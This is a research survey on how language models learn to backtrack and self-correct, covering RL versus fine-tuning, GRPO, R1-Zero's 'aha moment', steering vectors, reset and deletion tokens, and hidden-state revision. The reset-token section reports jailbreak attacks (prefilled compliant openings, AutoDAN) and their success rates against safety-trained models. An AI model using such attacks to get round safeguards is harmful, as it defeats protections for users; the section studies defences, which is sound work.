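Fine-tuning on corrections trains a model to imitate revisions in existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This usually makes backtracking more common, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to backtrack or mainly gets them to use an ability they already have.

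### Why imitating corrections fell short

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied prompted self-correction, in which the model makes a second attempt in a new turn. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash either on its own successful corrections or on its wrong answers paired with right ones. In a variant of each method, they added examples in which both answers were right. The table shows the results on competition mathematics.

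| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Same, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

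Before training, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as it corrected wrong ones. Training on successful corrections made this worse, and the other methods mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the training data contains corrections of the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. In their tests, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. Second, a model can fit this kind of data by writing the best first answer it can and then barely changing it.

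The reinforcement learning had two stages. The first rewarded the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so there were still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewarded both answers and added a bonus for improving from one to the next. The bonus matters because a model can also earn the reward for its final answer by getting the first one right, without learning to correct mistakes. Training turned an 11.2-percentage-point drop in accuracy between the first and second answers into a gain of about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points.

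### How a reward for the final answer reinforces backtracking

The best-known reasoning models of 2025 had no such bonus. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for a right final answer and for putting the reasoning between the correct tags. It used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

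$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the dog-grooming problem, where the right answer is $70. If we ignore the reward for tags, each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0.

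| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 50%, writes "Wait", changes it to 30%, gives $70 | 1 | +1 |
| Gives $70, writes "Wait, let me double-check", gives $70 again | 1 | +1 |
| Uses 50%, gives $50 | 0 | −1 |
| Mistakes the discount for the price, gives $30 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. The "Wait" that fixed the discount gets the same +1 as the "Wait" that rechecked a right answer, and so does the false 50% in the top row.

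Over many groups, some of this misplaced credit cancels out. The false 50% will appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so its probability should fall overall. "Wait" becomes more common if answers with it succeed more often than answers without it. Needless uses of "Wait" probably increase along with the useful ones, because the same weights produce both and an extra check doesn't lower the reward unless the reward penalises length.

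If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model therefore has to sometimes backtrack successfully before this training can reinforce backtracking.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved that rewarding the outcome can teach a model to backtrack efficiently in a simplified setting. They treat reasoning as a search through a graph with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links, each made of $L$ parallel edges. A model that reaches the end of the wrong branch has to return to the fork. After crossing each link on the way back, it can take one edge towards the fork or any of $L$ edges back towards the dead end, so a model that chooses at random keeps turning round.

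Fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths doesn't fix this, because those paths never include a dead end. The fine-tuned model takes time proportional to $W L^K$ to reach a target, while a model trained by reinforcement learning with a length penalty takes time proportional to $WK$. With three branches, three links and five edges, these expressions equal 375 and 9. Wei and Kim also show that a model can learn efficient backtracking by imitating the reinforcement-learned model's traces, which include dead ends. In their setting, imitation fails only because the shortest-path examples lack dead ends, much as Ye and colleagues found with error-free training data.

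### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. While solving an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives can develop such strategies by itself.

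DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

Simpler explanations could account for part of the change in both results. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and R1-Zero's answers immediately became much longer. This may have contributed to the late rise in "wait", though not to its first appearances. Longer texts also tend to contain more uses of any given word, which affected Tsui's comparison of training sets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's answers to a set of 500 mathematics questions were about eight times as long as the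 base model's. If DeepSeek's figures are counts per answer, reflective words as a group may not have become more common relative to answer length.

Liu and colleagues also challenged the idea that the behaviour was new. They gave the same 500 questions to several base models and looked for self-reflection with both a keyword search and a judge model. Nearly all the base models showed some, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, that model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and went on to a correct formula. A question counted if any one of eight answers contained self-reflection, so the test doesn't show that the behaviour was common.

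DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no reasoning traces to copy, but its base model had already learned to write self-checking phrases from its pretraining text, which makes R1-Zero a weaker counterexample to the training-text explanation. Qwen models often wrote "double-check", while Llama models wrote "think again", and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers that contained reflection weren't always more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. They note that reflection could still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

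Liu and colleagues identified a flaw in GRPO that may encourage unproductive reflection. The algorithm divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. In the example above, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 for one of 1,000. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, so the flaw explains only part of the growth.

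A model can correct itself without the wording of R1-Zero's "aha moment". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without the "Wait, wait" tone. The later R1 model is less useful for testing where the wording comes from, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning.

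### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, models that start with different behaviors should benefit from it differently. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

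Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B both began with low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already backtracked, checked its results, set subgoals, and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to show particular behaviours.

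| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with backtracking and other behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Similar solutions, all with wrong answers | Same as with right answers |

The placeholder result shows that extra length alone doesn't help. The wrong answers probably did no harm because fine-tuning only had to teach the behaviour, and reinforcement learning could then reward the uses that led to right answers. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two.

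Countdown may exaggerate the value of backtracking, because playing it mostly means trying combinations and abandoning the ones that fail. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also tried more general data. They had a larger Qwen model select mathematical web documents that contained the four behaviours and rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama improved as much as Qwen on Countdown. A control set of the same size and format, made from documents that showed little of these behaviours, helped much less.

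Missing habits only partly explain why Llama gained so little. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the same Llama model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first gave the model extra pretraining on mathematics, including questions and answers, it reached 20.7%. Their experiments didn't separate mathematical knowledge from reasoning habits, but the control in the Countdown experiment did, so that experiment is better evidence that the habits themselves matter.

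### Whether base models already have the skills

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that made the base model produce that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers, while the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add and when.

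The researchers tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. On average, steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating traces, or about 8% if one averages all the figures in the paper's table. The next table compares three reasoning models with the same 32-billion-parameter base model on competition mathematics.

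| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation can change the skills themselves. Their controls suggest that both the choice of step and its timing matter. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the difference, but adding a randomly chosen vector recovered only 20% to 28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger pair and made the smaller one worse.

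These results don't show that the base model could have done this alone. The vectors were trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so they may contain some of what the reasoning model had learned. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean that their method failed to find suitable vectors. The 76% is based on overall accuracy, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the ability to backtrack the base model already had. Ward and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that point, because their base-model direction induces backtracking in the reasoning model.

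Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a similar approach with single tokens, comparing Qwen3 4B's base model with a version they had trained by GRPO. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Its answers were only twice as long, so here the word did become much more common relative to answer length.

The base model solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%. In a second test, the base model generated the answers, but the trained model's most probable token replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training.

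Few of the replacements were correction markers. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, opening words, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6% of the replacements. Most of the others were ordinary changes of wording. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model's advantage therefore can't come simply from writing "Wait" more often. It has to use the word in suitable places and continue well afterwards.

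### What is created and what is amplified

Studies from 2026 confirm that reinforcement learning can increase backtracking beyond what a model learns by imitation. *BODHI* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with distilled versions, which learn from another model's outputs. For SmolLM3 3B, the average probability of backtracking was 16.9% with reinforcement learning and 6.5% with distillation. For Qwen3 8B, it was 15.4% and 0.7%. The models trained by reinforcement learning also recovered more often from misleading steps, so the extra backtracking wasn't just a change in style.

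An experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests how this amplification happens. The models could already reason in more than one way, each suited to a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that used forward reasoning closely matched the share of training problems suited to it. Backtracking may become more common for the same reason if it often helps solve the training problems.

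Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' base model solved 61.6% of the competition problems and the trained model 61.4%. On those problems, training made right answers more frequent but didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the opposite on a different task. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B could simplify logic circuits within 16 attempts in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 attempts before. They conclude that training combined weak components from the base model into reliable strategies. They didn't study backtracking specifically, but their result shows that a model can have the components of a skill without being able to combine them reliably.

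This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies backtracking more than it creates it. Base models already write reversals and can sometimes complete them successfully. Training seems to add better control over when to reverse and what to do next, which fits the claim in *Backtracking is Decorative* that it adds a gate between an existing evaluator and the written reversal. This control may be new even if its parts existed before training.

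It is less clear whether models also become better at detecting errors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may sharpen a model's sense of when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they didn't measure this. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured error detection in a model that generates images and revises them. A linear probe predicted whether an image was correct about equally well in the original model, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning (AUROC 0.80 to 0.82). Yet three rounds of revision improved accuracy by 11 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 2 points after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning therefore made this model better at fixing errors but hardly changed how well the probe could detect them, though the same may not hold for text.

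Counting written reversals can also miss changes in how a model searches. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on failed attempts.

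## Deletion tokens and revision in hidden states

A model can revise an answer without writing "Wait". Some researchers train a model to produce a special token that makes software delete text, and some models change their leading answer internally before they write anything. Both cases are relevant to the stylistic explanation, because ordinary text contains no deletion tokens to imitate and a hidden change of answer has no wording.

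### Reset tokens

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) gave models a reset token that withdraws everything written so far in a reply. A model that has begun to explain where to hide cocaine at work can use the token to withdraw that opening and then refuse.

The training has two stages. For the first, the researchers took prompts that each had a safe and an unsafe response. They cut the unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier judged the opening unsafe, then fine-tuned the model to follow that opening with the reset token and the safe response. If $x$ is the prompt, $u$ the unsafe opening, $r$ the reset token and $s$ the safe response, training minimises:

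$$L = -\log p(r, s \mid x, u) - \log p(s \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening $u$, and the second trains it to give the safe response directly. Neither term raises the probability of $u$, so the model doesn't learn to write unsafe openings.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. In some pairs, the model learns to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe response over the full unsafe response. In others, it learns to prefer a safe response over one that begins safely, resets and then becomes unsafe, which discourages needless resets.

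When the model produces the token, software removes it and everything before it from the reply the user receives. The deleted text stays in the model's context, so a reset works much like "Wait" for the model. Seeing that text may help the model write a safer response.

The table shows results on 1,033 prompts that ask for harmful content. The comparison models were trained on the same data but without resets. Helpfulness is the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale.

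| Model and training | Unsafe replies, no reset token | Unsafe replies, reset token | Replies that reset | Helpfulness, no reset token | Helpfulness, reset token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, first stage | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 5.05 | 4.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama 3 8B, first stage | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.67 | 6.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

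With imitation alone, the models rarely reset, and most of the safety gain came with the second stage. The models then reset too often. Llama reset in about half of its replies, although the comparison model gave an unsafe reply to only 5.2% of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets followed safe openings. On these prompts, the resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and cut the rate of useful text by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety.

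Resets worked best when an attacker wrote a compliant opening into the model's reply. Llama reset in 98.9% of these cases, and unsafe replies fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. Resets worked less well against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt. Llama reset in 84.5% of replies, but 37.0% of all replies were still unsafe. Only 15.5% of replies had no reset, so at least 21.5% of all replies were unsafe despite one. A reset leaves the prompt in place, so whatever caused the first unsafe opening can cause another.

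Zhang and colleagues doubt that the method would extend easily to reasoning errors. Unsafe text is often obvious once written, but a wrong step in a calculation may look correct.

### Deleting only the faulty part

A reset discards good text if the problem appears late in a long answer. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, therefore trained models to name the type of violation and give the number of tokens to delete. Software removes those tokens from the user's view, but they again stay in the model's context.

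After fine-tuning the models on examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging each reply. The reward was +1 for a reply that was safe from the start or that the model corrected, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, and −1 for an unsafe reply with no deletion.

On a set of harmful requests, the trained model gave an unsafe reply 1% of the time, compared with 24% for an ordinary chat model. When the researchers blocked the deletion tokens, the trained model's rate rose to 18%. This indicates that most of the improvement depended on deletion, although Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid writing unsafe text. The reward may explain the reliance on deletion, since it gives a corrected reply as much credit as one that never needed correcting.

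The errors that a model learns to delete depend on the errors in its training data. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models that write by taking actions such as inserting a token, moving a cursor or deleting the previous token. In 5% of places, the training data contained a wrong token followed by a deletion and the right token. The wrong tokens came from up to four positions away in the same text, so they often repeated a nearby token.

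Diab then inserted single mistakes and measured the probability that the model would delete them next. The probability was 0.85 to 0.87 for a repeat of the previous token and 0.14 to 0.19 for a random token. For a plausible wrong token it was 0.05, about the same as for a correct one (0.04).

Changing the source of the wrong tokens changed what the model deleted. The table shows the probability of deletion in models with 100 million parameters.

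| Wrong tokens in training | After a random token | After a repeated token | After correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from nearby text | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Drawn at random by word frequency | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Plausible guesses from GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

These models seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of mistake rather than errors in general. They learned little even from training on plausible mistakes, which are the kind a model usually makes. Larger models may do better, since judging whether a word fits can require knowledge that these small models lack.

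### Self-backtracking in search problems

The methods above leave the wrong text in the context. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues had the model mark a bad step, then used software to return the model to the point before that step. They tested this mainly on Countdown, the number game described earlier.

Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. Each of the others contained a correct partial solution followed by a wrong step, and ended with a backtrack token. For example, one problem gives the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10 and the target 62. A training example starts correctly with 45 − 39 = 6, then breaks the rules by using 39 again, and ends with the token. Training masks the wrong step, as it can with retry data.

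To solve a new problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model samples $N$ continuations, and the software keeps those without a backtrack token as candidates.
2. The software takes $\sqrt{N}$ of the continuations that end in the token, removes the last step from each and has the model continue from there. It repeats this up to $b$ times.
3. The software returns the candidate that the model considers most probable, adjusted for length.

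The table gives accuracy on Countdown problems with new combinations of numbers but targets that had appeared in training. Results on new targets were similar.

| Training data and method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, greedy decoding | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Best of 8 answers, chosen by a reward model | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Backtracking data, greedy decoding | 28.9% | 31.1% |
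| Backtracking data, $N = 8$, never going back | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Backtracking data, $N = 32$, never going back | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Backtracking data, $N = 32$, going back once | 73.5% | 68.8% |

Backtracking contributed little of the gain. The full method raised the 1B model's accuracy by 44.6 points over greedy decoding on the same data, but discarding marked attempts was enough to gain 41.7 of those points. Sampling several answers must account for some of that, but the method also beat a separate reward model by 25 points when both had eight samples. The token therefore seems to work mainly as an error detector built into the model.

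With greedy decoding, training on the backtracking data hardly changed accuracy on Countdown, probably because no software acted on the token. But on 30-by-30 mazes, the same kind of data raised greedy accuracy from 50.8% to 83.0%, and the full method reached 91.9%. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the two tasks.

They also fine-tuned the 1B model on correct solutions that its search had found. After three rounds, it solved 79.6% of Countdown problems by greedy decoding, using an average of 34 tokens. The search had solved fewer, which suggests that a model can learn from its revisions and then solve more problems without revising.

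### Rolling back from outside the model

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, use a monitor instead of the model itself to determine when to backtrack. The monitor tracks the residual stream in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. It triggers a rollback when, at the same token, the residual vector largely reverses direction from the previous token (a cosine similarity below −0.6) and the next-token probabilities are widely spread.

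Software then deletes the latest token from the model's stored context, adds a steering vector and generates the token again. To make the steering vectors, the researchers took problems that the model had answered wrongly and, for each problem, subtracted the activity at the first reversal from the activity at the same position in a correct solution. They grouped the differences into 142 directions, and the software chooses the one that best matches the current activity.

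The method raised accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 28.8% to 44.0%, correcting 80 wrong answers and making only 4 right ones wrong. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose only from 79.8% to 81.6%. On the much harder AIME competition, the model solved 5 of 60 problems with or without the method.

Error detection probably doesn't explain the large gain. In a test on 200 solutions, the monitor flagged 40 of the 150 wrong ones and 11 of the 50 right ones. About 78% of its flags were correct, but flagging solutions at random would have given 75%. The method also used 752 tokens per problem, while the reported token count for sampling 16 ordinary answers implies about 254 per answer. The average problem had only 1.61 rollbacks of one token each, which can't account for the roughly 500 extra tokens. The answers must have been much longer, which may have contributed to the gain.

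Activity in layer 14 predicted wrong answers better than layer 16 did (AUROC 0.718 versus 0.652), but accuracy was only 29.2% when the method used layer 14. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the best layer for detecting errors may not be the best one for correcting them. They also note that they had prepared the steering vectors for layer 16, and this mismatch alone could explain the low accuracy.

### Changes of answer before any text

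Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps in their hidden states instead of writing them down. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into token probabilities. The number of passes through the block varied during training, so the final layers learned to decode the hidden state after any pass. Researchers can therefore see which answer the model would give if it stopped after a given pass.

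Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 four-choice questions, with the options in 25 different orders, and ran the block 30 times. On a question about how to classify starfish, the leading answer changed from "fish" to the correct answer, "echinoderm". They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes in a row and another later led for at least three and was the final answer.

By this definition, Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases, and those cases had "34% higher accuracy" than the rest. Cui and Ye don't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points, but a relative difference fits their other figures better. About 52% of backtracks ended on the right answer, so a relative difference would put the accuracy of the other cases at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

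Cui and Ye attribute the higher accuracy to the revision itself, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The cases with and without backtracks may involve different questions, and Cui and Ye didn't test how Huginn performs when it is prevented from changing its answer.

The abandoned answer was usually tempting. In 72% of backtracks it was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, in 22% the second closest and in 6% the least close. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but a third is a fairer baseline because these figures cover only the three wrong options. The figures add up to 100%, so either Huginn never abandoned a right answer or the analysis left those cases out.

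Huginn took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was right, its probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

### Hidden revision and the stylistic explanation

Huginn changes its answer before it writes anything, so these changes can't come from a habit of writing "Wait". They show that a network can move from a plausible wrong answer to a right one through computation alone. The stylistic explanation therefore can't account for every kind of revision, though it may still explain many written reversals.

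The changes also don't show that Huginn detects an error. If the score for "fish" rose quickly and leveled off while the score for "echinoderm" rose slowly and eventually passed it, that would count as a backtrack even if no part of the network had evaluated "fish" and rejected it. Steering or ablation could test for such an evaluation, but Cui and Ye only observed the probabilities.

There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to ordinary transformers, which run each layer once per token and can't repeat a block until the answer settles. Huginn also changed its leading answer before it produced any text, which is closer to revising a tentative answer than to retracting one already written. Cui and Ye tested only one model, on a small set of questions they wrote themselves.

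Even in Huginn, hidden revision may not be step-by-step reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracked Huginn's activity on 67 short arithmetic problems that it solved correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model working in steps should favour 6 before 7. Instead, both numbers became more likely together in the early passes, with the final answer ahead.

They also found that readings of Huginn's activity depended heavily on the layer and decoding method. At the end of the repeated block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while Huginn's own final layers gave digits. Cui and Ye used the final layers at the same point, so this doesn't undermine their readings. But most ordinary models have no layers trained to decode their intermediate activity, which would make a similar study harder to interpret.

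More passes also did little to replace written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues told Huginn to answer grade-school problems immediately, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it scored 24.9% under the stricter of two scoring rules.

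## Whether answers with backtracking are more accurate

Traces that contain backtracking are usually less accurate than traces that don't. Much of this difference arises because models backtrack more when a problem is hard or an attempt is already going wrong, so it is weak evidence about whether backtracking helps. Tracking how the answer changes within each trace gives a more direct estimate. On mathematics problems, the text that reasoning models write after their first answer raises accuracy by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

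### Errors fixed and right answers lost

Backtracking raises accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the model later fixes, and $l$ the share of right answers that it later abandons for wrong ones. Then:

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)\,f - a\,l$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 first answers right, then fixes 20% of the wrong ones and abandons 5% of the right ones. It gains 8 answers and loses 3, so its accuracy rises to 65%. A model with the same two rates that starts with 90 right answers gains 2 and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 87.5%. Revision raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy $a$ is below $f/(f+l)$, where $f$ is the share of wrong answers fixed and $l$ is the share of right answers abandoned. That threshold is 80% here, and a model that starts above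 it would have to fix a larger share of its wrong answers or abandon a smaller share of its right ones to improve.

*REIN* (2026) reports results for a model trained to write a draft, reflect on it, and then answer or abstain. Reflection fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and turned 22 of 2,454 right drafts into wrong answers (0.9%). The net gain was 60 right answers, or 1.9 percentage points, not counting any right drafts that the model withdrew by abstaining. At these rates, reflection would stop improving accuracy once about 92% of drafts were right.

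### Traces with and without a change of strategy

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who found changes of strategy in about 6% of more than a million traces, compared the accuracy of traces with and without one. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.57% of the traces with a change ended in a right answer, compared with 16.44% of the others.

Roughly four-fifths of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. The model almost never solved the sliding-block puzzles, and those puzzles made up about 83% of its traces with a change of strategy. Even if changing strategy had made no difference to accuracy on any task, traces with a change would have been only about 5% accurate overall.

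A fairer comparison uses traces on the same problem. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fitted a logistic regression that gives every problem its own baseline:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \alpha_{\text{problem}} + \beta\,T + \gamma\,S$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and $S$ is 1 if the trace contains a change of strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline $\alpha$ accounts for the difficulty of the problem. The last column of the table shows $\gamma$ converted to an average difference in accuracy, in percentage points.

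| Model and task | Right, with a change | Right, without | Raw gap | Gap within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, sliding blocks | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

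On mathematics, the gap shrinks by more than half in all three models, and by more than three-quarters in the 7B model. Hard problems lead to both more changes of strategy and more wrong answers, which makes changing strategy look more harmful than it is. The remaining gap is negative and statistically significant. The positive result on crosswords could easily be due to chance.

The changes didn't become helpful with training, and they didn't help when the model was uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics traces in which the 1.5B model was least certain of its next tokens, those with a change were 7.4 percentage points less accurate than those without.

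d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also searched for "aha" moments in a stricter sense. They wanted a problem that the model had nearly always failed at earlier points in training, and on which traces with a change of strategy now did better than average. At the highest temperature and with the loosest thresholds, 92 of 16,000 combinations of mathematics problem and training checkpoint qualified. Some of those may be luck, because each combination had only eight traces. In two of the published examples, a single trace changed strategy and a single trace was right.

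These results may not apply to strong reasoning models, because the main model was small and mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens. In this set-up, DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of the MATH-500 competition problems right when it didn't change strategy and 20% when it did. A later version of R1 scores 98.4% on the same problems when it can reason at length, and it writes about 2,200 tokens on average before its first answer. The limit probably explains much of R1's low score. It may also have widened the gap between answers with and without a change of strategy, since a model that abandons one approach after 400 tokens has only 350 left to finish another.

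### Attempts that have already gone wrong

Comparing traces on the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for whether the model has already made a mistake. Suppose a model tries one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it makes no early mistake, never backtracks and is right 90% of the time. In the other 20 it makes an early mistake and backtracks, which raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. A regression within problems would still show a large negative effect of backtracking, because traces with backtracking are right less often than traces without it (30% against 90%).

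Real traces show signs of this pattern. *Re²* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same problem and found that longer attempts were less often right, typically because of a serious early mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that when a trace contained no detectable failure, chat models and reasoning models were both right 96% to 99% of the time. So comparing traces with and without backtracking partly means comparing attempts that had an error to fix with attempts that didn't.

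Reasoning training improves recovery from failures on some tasks but not on others. In traces that contained a failure, reasoning models still reached the right answer 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles, two to three times the rate of chat models. On a set of logic questions, chat models recovered more often.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied ten reasoning models, including R1, Qwen3 235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sampled 16 traces per question and had a judge model label each passage as progress or review, where review means checking, restating or undoing earlier work. To compare traces within each question, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's figures. In most models, traces with a larger share of review were less accurate. Claude 3.7 was an exception on mathematics, where more review went with higher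 accuracy.

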